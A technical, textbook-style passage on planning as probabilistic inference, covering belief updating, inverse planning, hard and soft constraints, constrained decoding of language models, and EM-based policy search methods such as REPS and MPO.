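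An agent that can't see the whole state carries a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. A short inference updates the belief after each action:

```
update_belief(belief, action, observation):
    state      = draw from belief
    next_state = simulate(state, action)
    condition(observation expected in next_state == observation)
    return next_state
```

This condition is something the agent has actually observed, so it doesn't make the agent optimistic. The planner then chooses actions based on the agent's belief about the state instead of the state itself, and it simulates the observations the agent might make and the belief updates that would follow.

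As in the T-maze, such a planner seeks information without needing a bonus for it. In one example from the textbook, a visitor to a city knows a restaurant of quality 3. Two others are further away, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, and the visitor can tell them apart only by walking up to them. An agent that ignores what it will learn values each distant restaurant at 2.5 and prefers the familiar one. An agent that simulates its own belief updates expects to find the better restaurant, which is worth 5 minus a small penalty for walking, so it makes the trip.

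Planning over beliefs soon becomes intractable, so Evans and colleagues also describe an agent that needs less computation because it assumes it will stop learning after a set number of steps. It performs well on simple bandits, but if the limit is too low, it behaves like the visitor who stays with the familiar restaurant.

### Learning the parameters of a policy

The programs above work out a new action for each state or belief. In *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs* (2016), van de Meent, Paige and colleagues instead write the agent as an algorithm with adjustable parameters and learn those parameters in advance. They present their method as a variant of one that David Wingate and colleagues proposed in 2011, which puts a prior on the policy itself so that the search favours policies with the structure the modeller expects.

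Their program draws the policy's parameters from a prior, runs the agent in a simulated world, and weights the run by exp(β × reward), where β is one divided by the temperature. The average weight is the marginal likelihood, or the probability of success before anyone knows how the run went:

Z(λ) = E[exp(β × reward)]

The numbers λ describe the prior on the parameters, and learning means adjusting them. At each step, the learning program:

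1. runs the simulation 1,000 times with parameters drawn from the current prior;
2. shifts the prior towards parameter values that appeared in runs with above-average rewards, and away from those in runs with below-average rewards;
3. uses the result as the new prior.

The set of random choices the program makes can differ from run to run. For example, an agent that never reaches a junction never draws a preference between the roads there. The program therefore averages each parameter's update over only the runs that used that parameter.

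The derivation by van de Meent and colleagues shows that this algorithm's update follows the gradient of expected reward, because the prior moves after every step. They describe it instead as gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood, Z, and say that maximizing Z is equivalent to maximizing expected reward, which is not true in general. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, always gambling has a marginal likelihood of 0.20 and always playing safe has 0.135, although the gamble's average reward is much worse. Because the algorithm follows expected reward, it would learn to play safe. It belongs to the same family as REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method from 1992.

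They tried the method on three problems in which the agent doesn't know the initial state of the world:

- In the Canadian traveller problem, a driver crosses a road network in which bad weather has closed some roads, and finds out which only on reaching them. The agent explores by depth-first search, a systematic procedure that backs out of dead ends, and learns a preference for each road. On networks of 20 and 50 junctions, its average distance converged to that of a simple rule that needs no learning, which is to follow the shortest route that might still be open.
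- In RockSample, the policy could visit rocks only from left to right. On a 5-by-5 grid, the rover learned to collect a rock that lay on its way to another and cost nothing extra. The paper shows the routes but doesn't compare their rewards with those of any other method.
- In a one-player version of the game Guess Who, the agent has to identify one of 24 faces using 19 possible questions, and each answer is wrong one time in ten. The learned policy scores the questions with a table of weights applied to the agent's current belief. It clearly beat both random questions and a rule that picked the most useful next question without looking further ahead.

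The method converged in every run of more than 100 steps, or about 100,000 simulations. Guess Who gives the best evidence that learning helped, because the learned policy beat a rule that was already sensible. In the other two problems, much of the good behaviour came from the algorithm the programmers wrote. This built-in structure makes the search smaller, but a rover programmed to move left to right can never learn to go back for a rock it has passed, however valuable.

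### Agents that simulate other agents

An agent's simulator can include other agents, each running its own inference. In an example from the textbook, Alice and Bob want to meet but can't contact each other. Each has a 55% prior probability of going to the more popular of two bars. If Alice conditions on being in the same bar as a Bob who follows his prior, her probability of going there rises to 60%. If Bob also reasons about Alice in this way, and Alice takes his reasoning into account, the preference grows with each level of reasoning. With ten levels of reasoning by Alice, her probability is 98%.

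Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018), in *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, apply nested inference to a pursuit through a map of Bremen. A chaser looks for a runner whose start and destination are unknown, while the runner knows where the chaser is. The full program contains three models:

- The chaser imagines a route for itself and several for the runner, and gives more weight to routes on which it would see the runner for longer.
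- The imagined runner gives more weight to routes on which the chaser would see it for less time.
- The chaser that the runner imagines simply walks to a random destination.

The chaser takes one step of its plan and then runs the whole calculation again. Seaman and colleagues paired two kinds of chaser with two kinds of runner and ran each pairing 50 times:

| | Runner heads straight for its goal | Runner avoids the chaser |
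|---|---|---|
| Chaser expects a direct runner | 98% detected | 36% detected |
| Chaser expects an evasive runner | 98% detected | 56% detected |

Expecting an evasive runner increased detections of an evasive runner from 18 (36%) to 28 (56%) and did not reduce detections of a direct runner. The increase is about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain.

Seaman and colleagues also point out that their chaser averages exponentiated rewards over the imagined runners, rather than exponentiating the average reward. This brings back the optimism that the inner inference removed in Tom's case, so the chaser can prefer a route with a small chance of a long view to one that is better on average.

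The optimistic version is easier to compute because one imagined runner per chaser route is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average weight it uses. The corrected version computes each weight from an estimate of the average reward, and a rough estimate biases the weight, so each chaser route needs many imagined runners.

Even the version that needed less computation called the path planner about 57,000 times in a 28-step episode, with 2,048 imagined runners per step. Seaman and colleagues made just over 4 million calls to compare seven ways of dividing this computation between chaser routes and runner routes. Imagining more runners for each chaser route generally gave more consistent estimates, but they became less reliable when there were only 16 chaser routes. Each further level of reasoning multiplies the number of simulations again, unless the program can store and reuse results.

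### Inferring a goal from behaviour

An observer can run a planner in reverse to work out what somebody wants. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, propose that people understand each other in roughly this way, by assuming that others act rationally and asking which goals would explain their actions:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The planner supplies P(actions | goal). Suppose an observer thinks the traveller from the first example is equally likely to be going to the town or to an island that only the ferry reaches, and then sees the traveller board the ferry. A traveller going to the town who samples from the posterior takes the ferry 36% of the time, while one going to the island always takes it. The probability that the traveller is going to the island is therefore 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 74%.

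*Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues, 2017) uses an existing path planner, written in C, as its model of the agent. The planner grows a tree of random paths from the start until one reaches the goal, then shortens that path. It can repeat the process and keep the shortest result. The number of repeats and refinements determines how close to optimal the simulated agent is, as the temperature does in other models. A modeller can therefore represent a hasty agent by making the planner search less.

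The difficulty is that nobody can compute the probability of a particular path, because the planner makes thousands of random choices that could lead to the same result. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues propose two ways around this. Both are forms of Metropolis–Hastings:

- One method picks a new goal and runs the planner again to get a new path. The unknown probabilities cancel in the rule for accepting or rejecting the change, so the program only has to compare how well the old and new paths fit the observations. Many of these planner runs go to waste.
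- The other method estimates the unknown probability by guessing which random choices could have produced the path. A neural network can learn to make these guesses, which may be fast enough for real-time use.

In the paper's demonstration, a drone flies around an enclosure. If the enclosure has an opening at the bottom, a drone with a goal inside would have gone straight in, so its goal is probably elsewhere. If the opening is blocked, the same flight could be a detour to another entrance, so a goal inside becomes somewhat probable. The three examples in the paper each took fewer than 50 lines of probabilistic code. The drone example shows sensible inferences, but it doesn't measure how often the program identifies the right goal.

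Inverse planning goes wrong if the observer assumes the wrong model of how a person plans. Evans and colleagues describe a person who has ten days to finish a task and does it on the last one. An observer who assumes consistent planning has to attribute the delay to a small reward for finishing or to random choice. In their alternative, the observer also infers how strongly the person favours the present over the future. The observer can then also explain the delay as procrastination by someone who cares a great deal about the task, but has more explanations to tell apart with the same data.

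In 2020, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modeled a different kind of imperfection. Their simulated agents plan a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again, so they sometimes run into dead ends. An observer with this model can recognize a person's goal even when the person fails to reach it. This observer inferred goals more accurately than methods based on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later built assistants that infer what help a person needs from both their actions and their spoken instructions.

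### When the sampler misses the best plan

A program defines the right answer exactly, but most programs are too large for exact inference, and an approximation can be badly wrong without any sign of error. Suppose one plan has a reward of 20 and a prior probability of one in a million, and every other plan has a reward of 0. At a temperature of 1, the exact posterior probability of the good plan is 99.8%. A sampler that draws 10,000 plans from the prior and weights them by exponentiated reward has a 99% chance of never drawing the good plan. If it never draws that plan, it estimates the plan's probability as 0.

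The effective sample size, a common check that Seaman and colleagues also report, wouldn't reveal this mistake. It measures how evenly the weight is spread over the samples. Here every sampled plan has the same weight, so the score is perfect. It would drop sharply only if the sampler happened to find the good plan.

A maximizer that searched by random sampling would miss the plan just as often. But a modeller also relies on the posterior to show how strongly the task favours each plan, and here the sampler gets that wrong too. Tolpin's experiment with flat tyres may be a milder example, since increasing the rewards made the policy worse when it should have improved it. Running the program on a version of the task small enough to solve exactly can reveal such errors, though a sampler that works on the small version may still fail on the full one.

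### Programs written by language models

Someone also has to write the simulator. Seaman and colleagues needed a map of a city, a path planner and a way to calculate what the chaser could see. Black-box methods like those of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduce this work where suitable code already exists, but they don't help with a situation that nobody has modelled before.

Language models can write some of these programs. In 2025, Lionel Wong and colleagues described a system in which a language model reads about a new situation, recalls relevant background knowledge and writes a probabilistic program for it. An inference algorithm then answers questions by conditioning the program on the stated facts. On short stories about sports, the system's answers matched people's judgments better than those the same language model gave when it answered directly or reasoned step by step. Agreement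 with people is a good measure for a theory of human reasoning, but it doesn't show that a program predicts what will actually happen, which is what a planner needs, because people can share the same wrong expectation.

Gabriel Grand and colleagues, also in 2025, used a language model to write the inference procedure as well. In their system, one model writes a program for searching for an answer and checking it, and many copies of a small model carry out the search. On writing tasks with strict constraints, such as requirements on the words in a text, the small models matched and sometimes beat much larger ones, including GPT-4o and o1. A program can check these constraints exactly, but its predictions about the effects of a physical action depend on the accuracy of the simulator.

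## Hard conditions and soft factors for encoding constraints

A modeller who wants a delivery robot to stay off the grass can remove every run in which the robot touches it, or keep those runs and make them less probable. A probabilistic program has one operation for each:

```
condition(test)   multiply the run's weight by 1 if the test passes, by 0 if it fails
factor(r)         multiply the run's weight by exp(r)
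```

The posterior probability of a run is its prior probability times its weight, divided by the total Z over all runs:

P(run | constraints) = P(run) × weight(run) / Z

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) treats both hard conditions and soft factors as potentials, which are functions that give each run a non-negative score. A program can multiply any number of potentials together.

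If r is zero or negative, a factor has the same effect as a hard condition on a biased coin:

factor(r) = condition(a coin that lands heads with probability exp(r) lands heads)

When r is −2, the coin lands heads 13.5% of the time, so about 135 of every 1,000 runs on the grass are kept. The optimality variable is a coin of this kind. As r falls towards minus infinity, the probability of heads approaches zero and the factor becomes a hard condition.

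### How rewards outbid a penalty

Suppose a shortcut across the grass is worth 6 more than the permitted path, both have equal prior probability, and the temperature is 1. With a penalty of 5, the shortcut is still ahead by 1. Its odds are e to 1, so the robot takes it 73% of the time. A penalty of 20 makes the shortcut's probability less than one in a million, but only as long as the rest of the task stays the same:

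| Situation | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 20 | Hard condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 73% | 0.00008% | 0% |
| The shortcut is worth 25 | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 0% |
| The temperature is 10 | 52% | 20% | 0% |
| There are a million such shortcuts | Almost 100% | 45% | 0% |

The third row assumes that the penalty is part of the reward, so the temperature divides it too. In the last row, each shortcut has the same prior probability as the single permitted path. This situation is common in long tasks, which usually have far more ways to break a rule than to follow it.

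A hard condition needs no calibration, because no reward can offset a weight of zero. However, it excludes only the violations that its test detects, and it allows no exceptions. If the robot should cross the grass to avoid hitting a child, a penalty is the better choice.

### What a hard condition costs

For a hard condition, Z is the probability that a run from the prior satisfies it. Rejection sampling needs 1/Z runs on average to keep one. If the robot has a 90% chance of staying off the grass at each of 100 steps, only about one run in 38,000 passes. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, point out that the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is exactly −log Z. The average number of runs needed therefore grows exponentially with this divergence.

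A hard condition also doesn't distinguish near misses from complete failures. A run that touches the grass once gets the same weight of zero as one that stays on the grass throughout, so the weights can't guide an algorithm that improves runs by small changes. A penalty for each step on the grass would rank these runs by how close they are to passing.

If no run satisfies a hard condition, Z is zero and the posterior is undefined. Mathematical treatments usually exclude this case. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), for example, assumes that a language model gives some probability to texts that satisfy the constraint. In practice, rejection sampling runs forever, which at first looks the same as sampling with a condition that only one run in a billion satisfies. A soft penalty always gives an answer, but if every run breaks the rule, the resulting plan does too.

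### Imposing a condition gradually

Sequential Monte Carlo, which Tolpin used to infer policies, reduces the computation needed by applying conditions and factors to partial runs, called particles. After each step it resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, so it does not continue runs that have already failed.

With 1,000 robots, about 100 touch the grass at each step, and copies of the survivors replace them. After 100 steps the program has 1,000 valid runs and has simulated 100,000 steps. Rejection sampling would simulate about 376,000 steps to get one valid run, even if it abandoned each run at the first violation. But the 1,000 runs aren't independent, because many share their early steps. Multiplying the fractions that survive each step gives an estimate of Z, which measures how restrictive the condition is.

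This works only if violations show up before the run ends. If the robot must stop within 1 cm of its charger, no run can fail until the end. A modeller can then tighten the condition in stages. Suppose one run in 1,024 stops close enough. Testing 1,000 runs directly would leave about one. The program can instead start with a looser tolerance that half the runs meet. It copies those runs to replace the rest, varies the copies with Metropolis–Hastings changes that keep them within the tolerance, and repeats the process with a stricter tolerance that half the new runs meet. After ten stages, it has about 1,000 runs that meet the real condition. Raising a penalty on the distance from the charger in stages works similarly.

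Tightening the tolerance requires a measure of how badly a run fails, which a yes/no test doesn't provide. If the condition is impossible to meet, the program gets stuck at some tolerance, but the modeller at least learns how close the robot can get.

### Conditions on chance events

Suppose the robot can take a fast route worth 2 more than a slow one. It collides with someone on 10% of fast trips and 0.1% of slow ones. The modeller conditions on there being no collision:

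P(route | no collision) ∝ P(route) × exp(reward) × P(no collision | route)

With equal priors and a temperature of 1, the fast route has a weight of 7.39 × 0.9 = 6.65 and the slow one 0.999, so the robot takes the fast route 87% of the time. Conditioning removes every run with a collision from the posterior, but a robot that acts on this posterior still collides on 8.7% of its trips, because pedestrians do not always get out of the way.

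The condition is a hard constraint on individual runs, but it acts on routes only as a soft factor. Multiplying a route's weight by 0.9 is the same as applying a factor of log 0.9, a penalty of about 0.1, which a reward of 2 outweighs. In general, conditioning on a chance event penalizes an action by −log P(event | action), which is small unless the event is unlikely given that action.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a collision under the policy itself:

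maximize E_π[reward] subject to P_π(collision) ≤ δ

The environment keeps its true probabilities here, as in Levine's correction. If δ is 1%, the robot can take the fast route on at most 9.1% of trips, since 0.091 × 0.1 + 0.909 × 0.001 is about 0.01. If the limit applies to every route separately, the fast route is out. A program can express this stricter version with an inner inference, like the one that averaged over Tom's dinners:

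```
route = draw a route from the action prior
risk  = share of simulated trips by this route that end in a collision
condition(risk <= 0.01)
factor(average reward of this route)
return route
```

The condition now tests something that the choice of route determines, so good luck can't satisfy it.

The modeller still has to choose δ, but a collision rate is easier to justify than a penalty of 5 or 20. The modeller also has to choose the period the limit covers, because a 1% limit at each of 100 steps allows a 63% chance of at least one collision over the whole trip. Checking a low limit takes many simulations, because 100 simulated trips on a route with a 3% risk will include no collisions about 5% of the time.

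### Why masking differs from conditioning

Text generation is a good place to measure how well programs handle hard conditions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the text so far. The program makes all the random choices itself, with no outside environment, so conditioning cannot change the probabilities of events the program doesn't control.

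Many systems enforce constraints by masking. Before each draw, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the constraint to zero and rescales the rest. This is fast, but it doesn't give the model's distribution conditioned on the constraint.

Suppose a model gives the first token a 0.9 probability of being A and a 0.1 probability of being B. The model then ends the text validly with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Masking leaves the probability of A at 0.9 because both tokens can still lead to a valid text. Conditioning on validity gives A a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the probability of A falls to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.09), or about 0.09.

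Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, write the correct rule as:

P(next token | valid text) ∝ P(next token) × c(text so far + next token)

Here c is the probability that the unconstrained model would complete the text validly. It plays the same role as the backward message in control as inference. Masking replaces c with 1 whenever a valid ending is possible, however improbable.

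Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then used masking to allow only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model started with 0, it had to produce 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates that if a model gives all the valid strings equal probability, masking produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17.

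The same thing happens in ordinary prose. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, had a model continue "The Fed says" using only words of five letters or fewer. Masking led to openings such as "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", which have no natural continuation within that limit.

Computing c exactly is hard in general. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove this even when the only constraint is that the text has a fixed length. They construct a model that writes random true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula. It stops if the values satisfy the formula and writes one more token if they don't. The probability of the shorter length is then the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing it means counting the formula's solutions,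 and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The proof covers the worst case, so approximations may still work well on ordinary models.

### Correcting masked text with weights

Lew and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo to correct the bias from masking. Each time the program masks some tokens, it multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability of the tokens that remain. In the example, about 900 of 1,000 particles start with A. The next mask leaves them only 1% of the probability, so their combined weight is 900 × 0.01 = 9. It leaves 90% for the 100 particles that start with B, so their combined weight is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Drawing new particles in proportion to weight gives A a share of 9/99, the correct 9%.

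Their paper demonstrates the method without measuring its accuracy. Loula and colleagues tested an extended version, which also uses checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running unfinished code or simulating a plan. The table shows scores between 0 and 1 with ten particles:

| Task | Plain model | Masking | Sequential Monte Carlo with slow checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an agent's goal in a formal language | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
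| Designing drug-like molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Writing data-science code | 0.21 | Not used | 0.41 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

On three of the four tasks, the method let small models beat models more than eight times larger. Most of the improvement came from the slow checks, which gave the sampler information that masking didn't provide. Correcting the weights without those checks raised the score from 0.56 to 0.60 on database queries and from 0.19 to 0.23 on molecules, and made no significant difference on goals.

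Lipkin and colleagues reduced the number of tokens that have to be tested. A vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, and masking tests every one. Their program draws a token, tests it, and if it fails, removes it and draws again. This gives the same distribution as masking, usually after two or three tests. On a pattern-matching task, it took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 seconds for masking.

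The program no longer knows the total probability of the valid tokens, which it needs for the weights. It estimates this number by continuing until it has drawn a second valid token:

estimate = (1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) / (total rejections + 1)

Suppose that after A, the valid ending has probability 0.01 and a single invalid token has the other 0.99. The program usually draws and rejects the invalid token first, which gives an estimate of 0.01/2 = 0.005. Occasionally it draws the valid ending first, and the estimate is 0.5 or 1. The estimates average exactly 0.01, and sequential Monte Carlo remains valid when its estimates are right on average.

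Using these weights with five particles gave the following results:

| Task | Score without weights | Score with weights | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON documents | 0.78 | 0.90 | 3.8 → 10.5 |
| Formal goals | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.8 → 2.6 |
| Database queries | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.1 → 5.3 |
| Molecules | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.6 → 1.5 |
| Pattern matching | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.1 → 0.4 |

Lipkin and colleagues attribute the results in the last two rows to the token tests being exact, so the program never reached a dead end. The pattern-matching score also measures only whether a text fits the pattern, so it would not detect a sampler that produced valid texts in the wrong proportions, as masking does with A and B.

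### Learning from invalid texts

Another approach is to learn c from earlier attempts. The algorithm of Park and colleagues starts out as masking and records how much probability it masked after each piece of text. In the example, one text that starts with A is enough to establish that c is 0.01 after A. The algorithm still uses a c of 1 after B, so it gives A a probability of 0.009/0.109, or 8%, on the next attempt. Once it has also generated a text that starts with B, it gives A the correct probability of 9%.

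Real texts have far more branches, and the algorithm can converge slowly. On one programming problem, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, it was still far from the right distribution after 2,000 samples, and only 69 were correct, compared with 363 for masking.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) avoids these biased early samples. Its program never masks a token while writing a text for the first time. It rejects any invalid text, records all the invalid tokens it could have drawn along the way, and removes their probability from later attempts. Every text it accepts is an exact sample from the conditional distribution. In the paper's arithmetic example, the model writes "0++". Ruling out only that beginning would remove 9% of the total probability, but also ruling out its invalid neighbours removes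 63%.

In generating XML files for software testing, the proposed method needed 440 attempts to produce 100 valid files, while plain rejection sampling couldn't do so in 2,000. On database queries, the proposed method was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for masking and 57.6% for plain rejection sampling, which needed only about two attempts per query. If a model usually satisfies the constraint, rejection sampling, the simplest exact method, may be enough.

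Parys and colleagues' method works poorly when violations appear late. If the constraint requires a particular word at position 20, each failure rules out only one of a huge number of openings.

After an error, masking goes back one token, and Park and colleagues' algorithm starts the text again. The method in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) goes back a random distance, usually to a recent point where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. This method is faster than starting again but only approximates the conditional distribution.

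Some papers make the calculation easier by restricting the model or the constraint. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) handles constraints that a machine with finitely many states can check. It uses hidden Markov models, which summarize the text so far in a limited number of states, and runs in polynomial time with guarantees that depend on some assumptions. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) applies similar constraints to models that write by gradually removing noise from a whole text. Given a partly noisy text, its algorithm draws exact samples of the finished text.

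*GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask but trains the model by reinforcement learning on the texts it writes under the mask, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In the example, if texts that start with A scored badly, training would make A less probable, so the model would write fewer of these texts under the mask. However, training optimizes for high reward rather than for reproducing the original model's distribution over valid texts.

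## Policy search by expectation-maximization

Conditioning a program can find good runs, but the agent has to repeat the search every time it faces the task. It can avoid this by training a policy on the runs that conditioning keeps. The trained policy succeeds more often, so its runs make better data for another round of training. Toussaint and Storkey did this with expectation-maximization (EM) in environments with known probabilities. The method also works when an agent can only try actions and observe the results.

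### A lower bound on the probability of success

Let τ be a trajectory and O a single optimality variable for the whole of it. EM looks for the policy π that maximizes:

log P(O = 1; π) = log Σ P(τ; π) × P(O = 1 | τ)

The sum runs over every possible trajectory, which makes direct maximization difficult. EM gets around this by introducing a second distribution over trajectories, q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so for any q:

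log P(O = 1; π) ≥ E_q[log P(O = 1 | τ)] − KL(q ‖ trajectories under π)

The right side is a lower bound. Levine's corrected planner maximizes a bound of the same form, but keeps the action prior fixed. EM improves q and the policy in turn:

1. **E-step (expectation).** Keep the policy and choose the best q. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence of q from the posterior given success, so the best q is that posterior. In practice, the agent runs its policy many times and weights each run by P(O = 1 | τ).
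2. **M-step (maximization).** Keep q and choose the policy that maximizes E_q[Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]. The environment's probabilities drop out because the policy doesn't affect them. This is ordinary maximum-likelihood training, in which the policy learns to imitate the runs and those with larger weights count for more.

The probability of success can't fall from one round to the next. The E-step makes the bound equal to the log-probability of success, the M-step never lowers it, and the new log-probability is at least as high as the new bound. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore classifies EM as a bound-optimization method. For the traveller choosing between road and ferry, the E-step gives the road a weight of 0.64, and the M-step makes this the new probability of taking the road. The bound rises from log 0.70 to log 0.73, and the probability of arriving on time rises to 0.76.

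A planner can also skip the M-step and reweight action sequences from scratch in every new situation, as the cross-entropy method does. Millidge and colleagues call this iterative inference, in contrast to amortised inference, which trains a policy that maps states directly to actions.

### The traveller after several rounds

Each round multiplies the odds of taking the road by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Starting from equal odds, the probability of the road after k rounds is:

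P(road) = 0.9^k / (0.9^k + 0.5^k)

| Rounds | Road, starting at 50% | On time, starting at 50% | Road, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| 1 | 64% | 76% | 17% |
| 2 | 76% | 81% | 26% |
| 3 | 85% | 84% | 39% |
| 5 | 95% | 88% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 89.9% | 98% |

Repeated conditioning therefore approaches the maximizer. Conditioning the original program once would give the same probabilities as k rounds if the traveller had to pick one route and arrive on time by it k days in a row. A ferry passenger who could easily be lucky once is unlikely to be lucky ten days in a row. Similarly, when rewards are exponentiated, k rounds at temperature α have the same effect as one round at α/k in a one-step choice with fixed rewards.

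With Russo's two slot machines, whose payout rates are almost equal, it takes 148 rounds to reach 95% on the better one.

### From rewards as weights to robot movements

In 1997, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton used non-negative rewards as the weights in the E-step, which guarantees that expected reward never falls. A designer with negative rewards has to add a constant first, and Dayan and Hinton observed that this slows learning. If the traveller added 1 to both success rates, the weights would be 1.9 and 1.5, and the probability of choosing the road would take 12 or 13 rounds, instead of 5, to reach about 95%.

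Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal brought the method to robot control in 2007 and called it reward-weighted regression. A robot's motor commands are continuous, so the M-step becomes a regression that predicts the command from the state, with more weight on commands that received higher rewards. Peters and Schaal considered only immediate rewards. They also passed the rewards through an increasing function to make them positive, and claimed that this wouldn't change which policy was best.

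Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, give a counterexample. One slot machine always pays 1, while another pays 2 a third of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2/3. Replacing each reward r with 3^r changes the averages to 3 and 11/3, so the worse machine now has the higher average. An agent that starts with equal odds of choosing either machine would, after ten rounds of EM with these weights, choose the worse one 88% of the time.

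This is the risk-seeking backup again. An algorithm can avoid it by using untransformed rewards or by averaging each action's rewards before taking the exponential.

PoWER, which Jens Kober and Jan Peters introduced in 2009, applied the idea to whole movements. It varies the parameters that shape a movement rather than adding separate noise to every motor command, because such noise tends to cancel out over a long movement and can damage the robot. It then averages the variations, weighted by the returns they led to. Kober and Peters used it to teach a robot arm to swing a ball on a string into a cup.

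### Relative entropy policy search

With a small batch of data, a policy that moves quickly towards the best results can settle too early on actions that happened to do well. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, point out that it may also give up on states in which the agent has tried only bad actions. Their method, known as REPS, limits how far each update can move from the data:

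maximize E_new[reward] subject to KL(new(s, a) ‖ data(s, a)) ≤ ε

Here data(s, a) is the share of each state and action in the data, and new(s, a) is their share under the new policy, which has to be consistent with how the environment responds. The solution has a familiar form:

π(a | s) ∝ data(s, a) × exp(δ(s, a) / η)

δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

The number δ measures how much better the action is than the state's value V suggests, and η is the temperature. The designer chooses ε, and the algorithm finds η and V by minimizing a second function, called the dual:

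g(η, V) = ηε + η log E_data[exp(δ(s, a) / η)]

A tighter limit leads to a higher temperature and so to more even weights.

Suppose the traveller starts from equal odds with ε set to 0.1. The best policy within this KL limit takes the road 72% of the time, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.42. If the traveller recorded success rates as percentages, the rewards would be 100 times larger, the algorithm would set the temperature to 42, and the policy would stay the same. With a fixed temperature, the policy would change with the unit of reward.

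The limit also sets the size of the step, regardless of how much the actions differ. On Russo's slot machines, one exact update with ε at 0.1 raises the probability of choosing the better machine from 50% to 72%, whereas conditioning on a payout raises it to 50.5%. The larger step is much faster if the estimates are right, but if an agent estimated the payout rates from 50 pulls of each machine, the worse one would look better about four times in ten, and the update would then move just as far in the wrong direction. Peters and colleagues advise choosing ε to suit the problem and the number of samples, and warn that a very large value can destroy the policy.

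"Relative Entropy Policy Search" compared its method, REPS, with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in small steps, on three problems with between two and nine states. REPS learned fastest on all three, averaged over 150 runs. It also learned faster than SARSA, a standard value-based algorithm, on a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

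A simulated table-tennis robot did less well. It chose among ready-made strokes and received a reward of 1 for each successful hit. Starting from a policy that succeeded 24% of the time, it could quickly get stuck at about 39%. With a better starting policy, it reached up to 59%. The KL limit slows the loss of alternatives but doesn't prevent it. In the traveller's case, the road's probability rises from 72% to 90%, then to 99.9%, and in the fourth round to 100%, after which the ferry's probability can't recover.

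### Separate limits for the two steps

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, adapted this approach to neural networks. Their algorithm, MPO, first trains one network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return of each action under the current policy. The E-step then computes better action probabilities for states drawn from a store of past experience:

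q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / η)

As in REPS, a limit on the KL divergence of q from π determines the temperature. The M-step trains the policy network to imitate q, with a separate limit on how much the network may change.

The E-step limit keeps the agent from relying too heavily on estimated values. The M-step limit keeps the network from overfitting to the few actions sampled in each state and from losing its randomness too soon. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that the M-step limit made training much more stable.

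REPS changes the distribution over states and actions together, whereas MPO changes only the action probabilities in each state. MPO can therefore use the Q network to compare many actions in a state without trying them in the environment. Because Q already averages over random outcomes, MPO with accurate estimates would also choose correctly in Štrupl and colleagues' counterexample. In longer tasks, MPO's E-step is only partial, because it improves the current action but assumes the agent will follow the old policy afterwards.

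Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO on 18 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid body, without retuning it for each task. MPO reached its best performance in fewer than 1,000 trajectories on average. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, it took about 70,000 trajectories to match the performance that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, reached in about a million.

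Much of this advantage probably comes from reusing old data, which PPO discards. In a more informative comparison, the researchers replaced MPO's automatic KL limit with a hand-set entropy bonus but still reused old data. This version also performed well when they tuned the bonus for each task, but no single setting worked reliably across tasks. The experiments therefore suggest that the KL limits are useful mainly for avoiding retuning.

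*V-MPO* (2019) changes the event the algorithm conditions on from success at the task to the new policy improving on the old one. It learns from the current policy's runs and weights each action by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same state.

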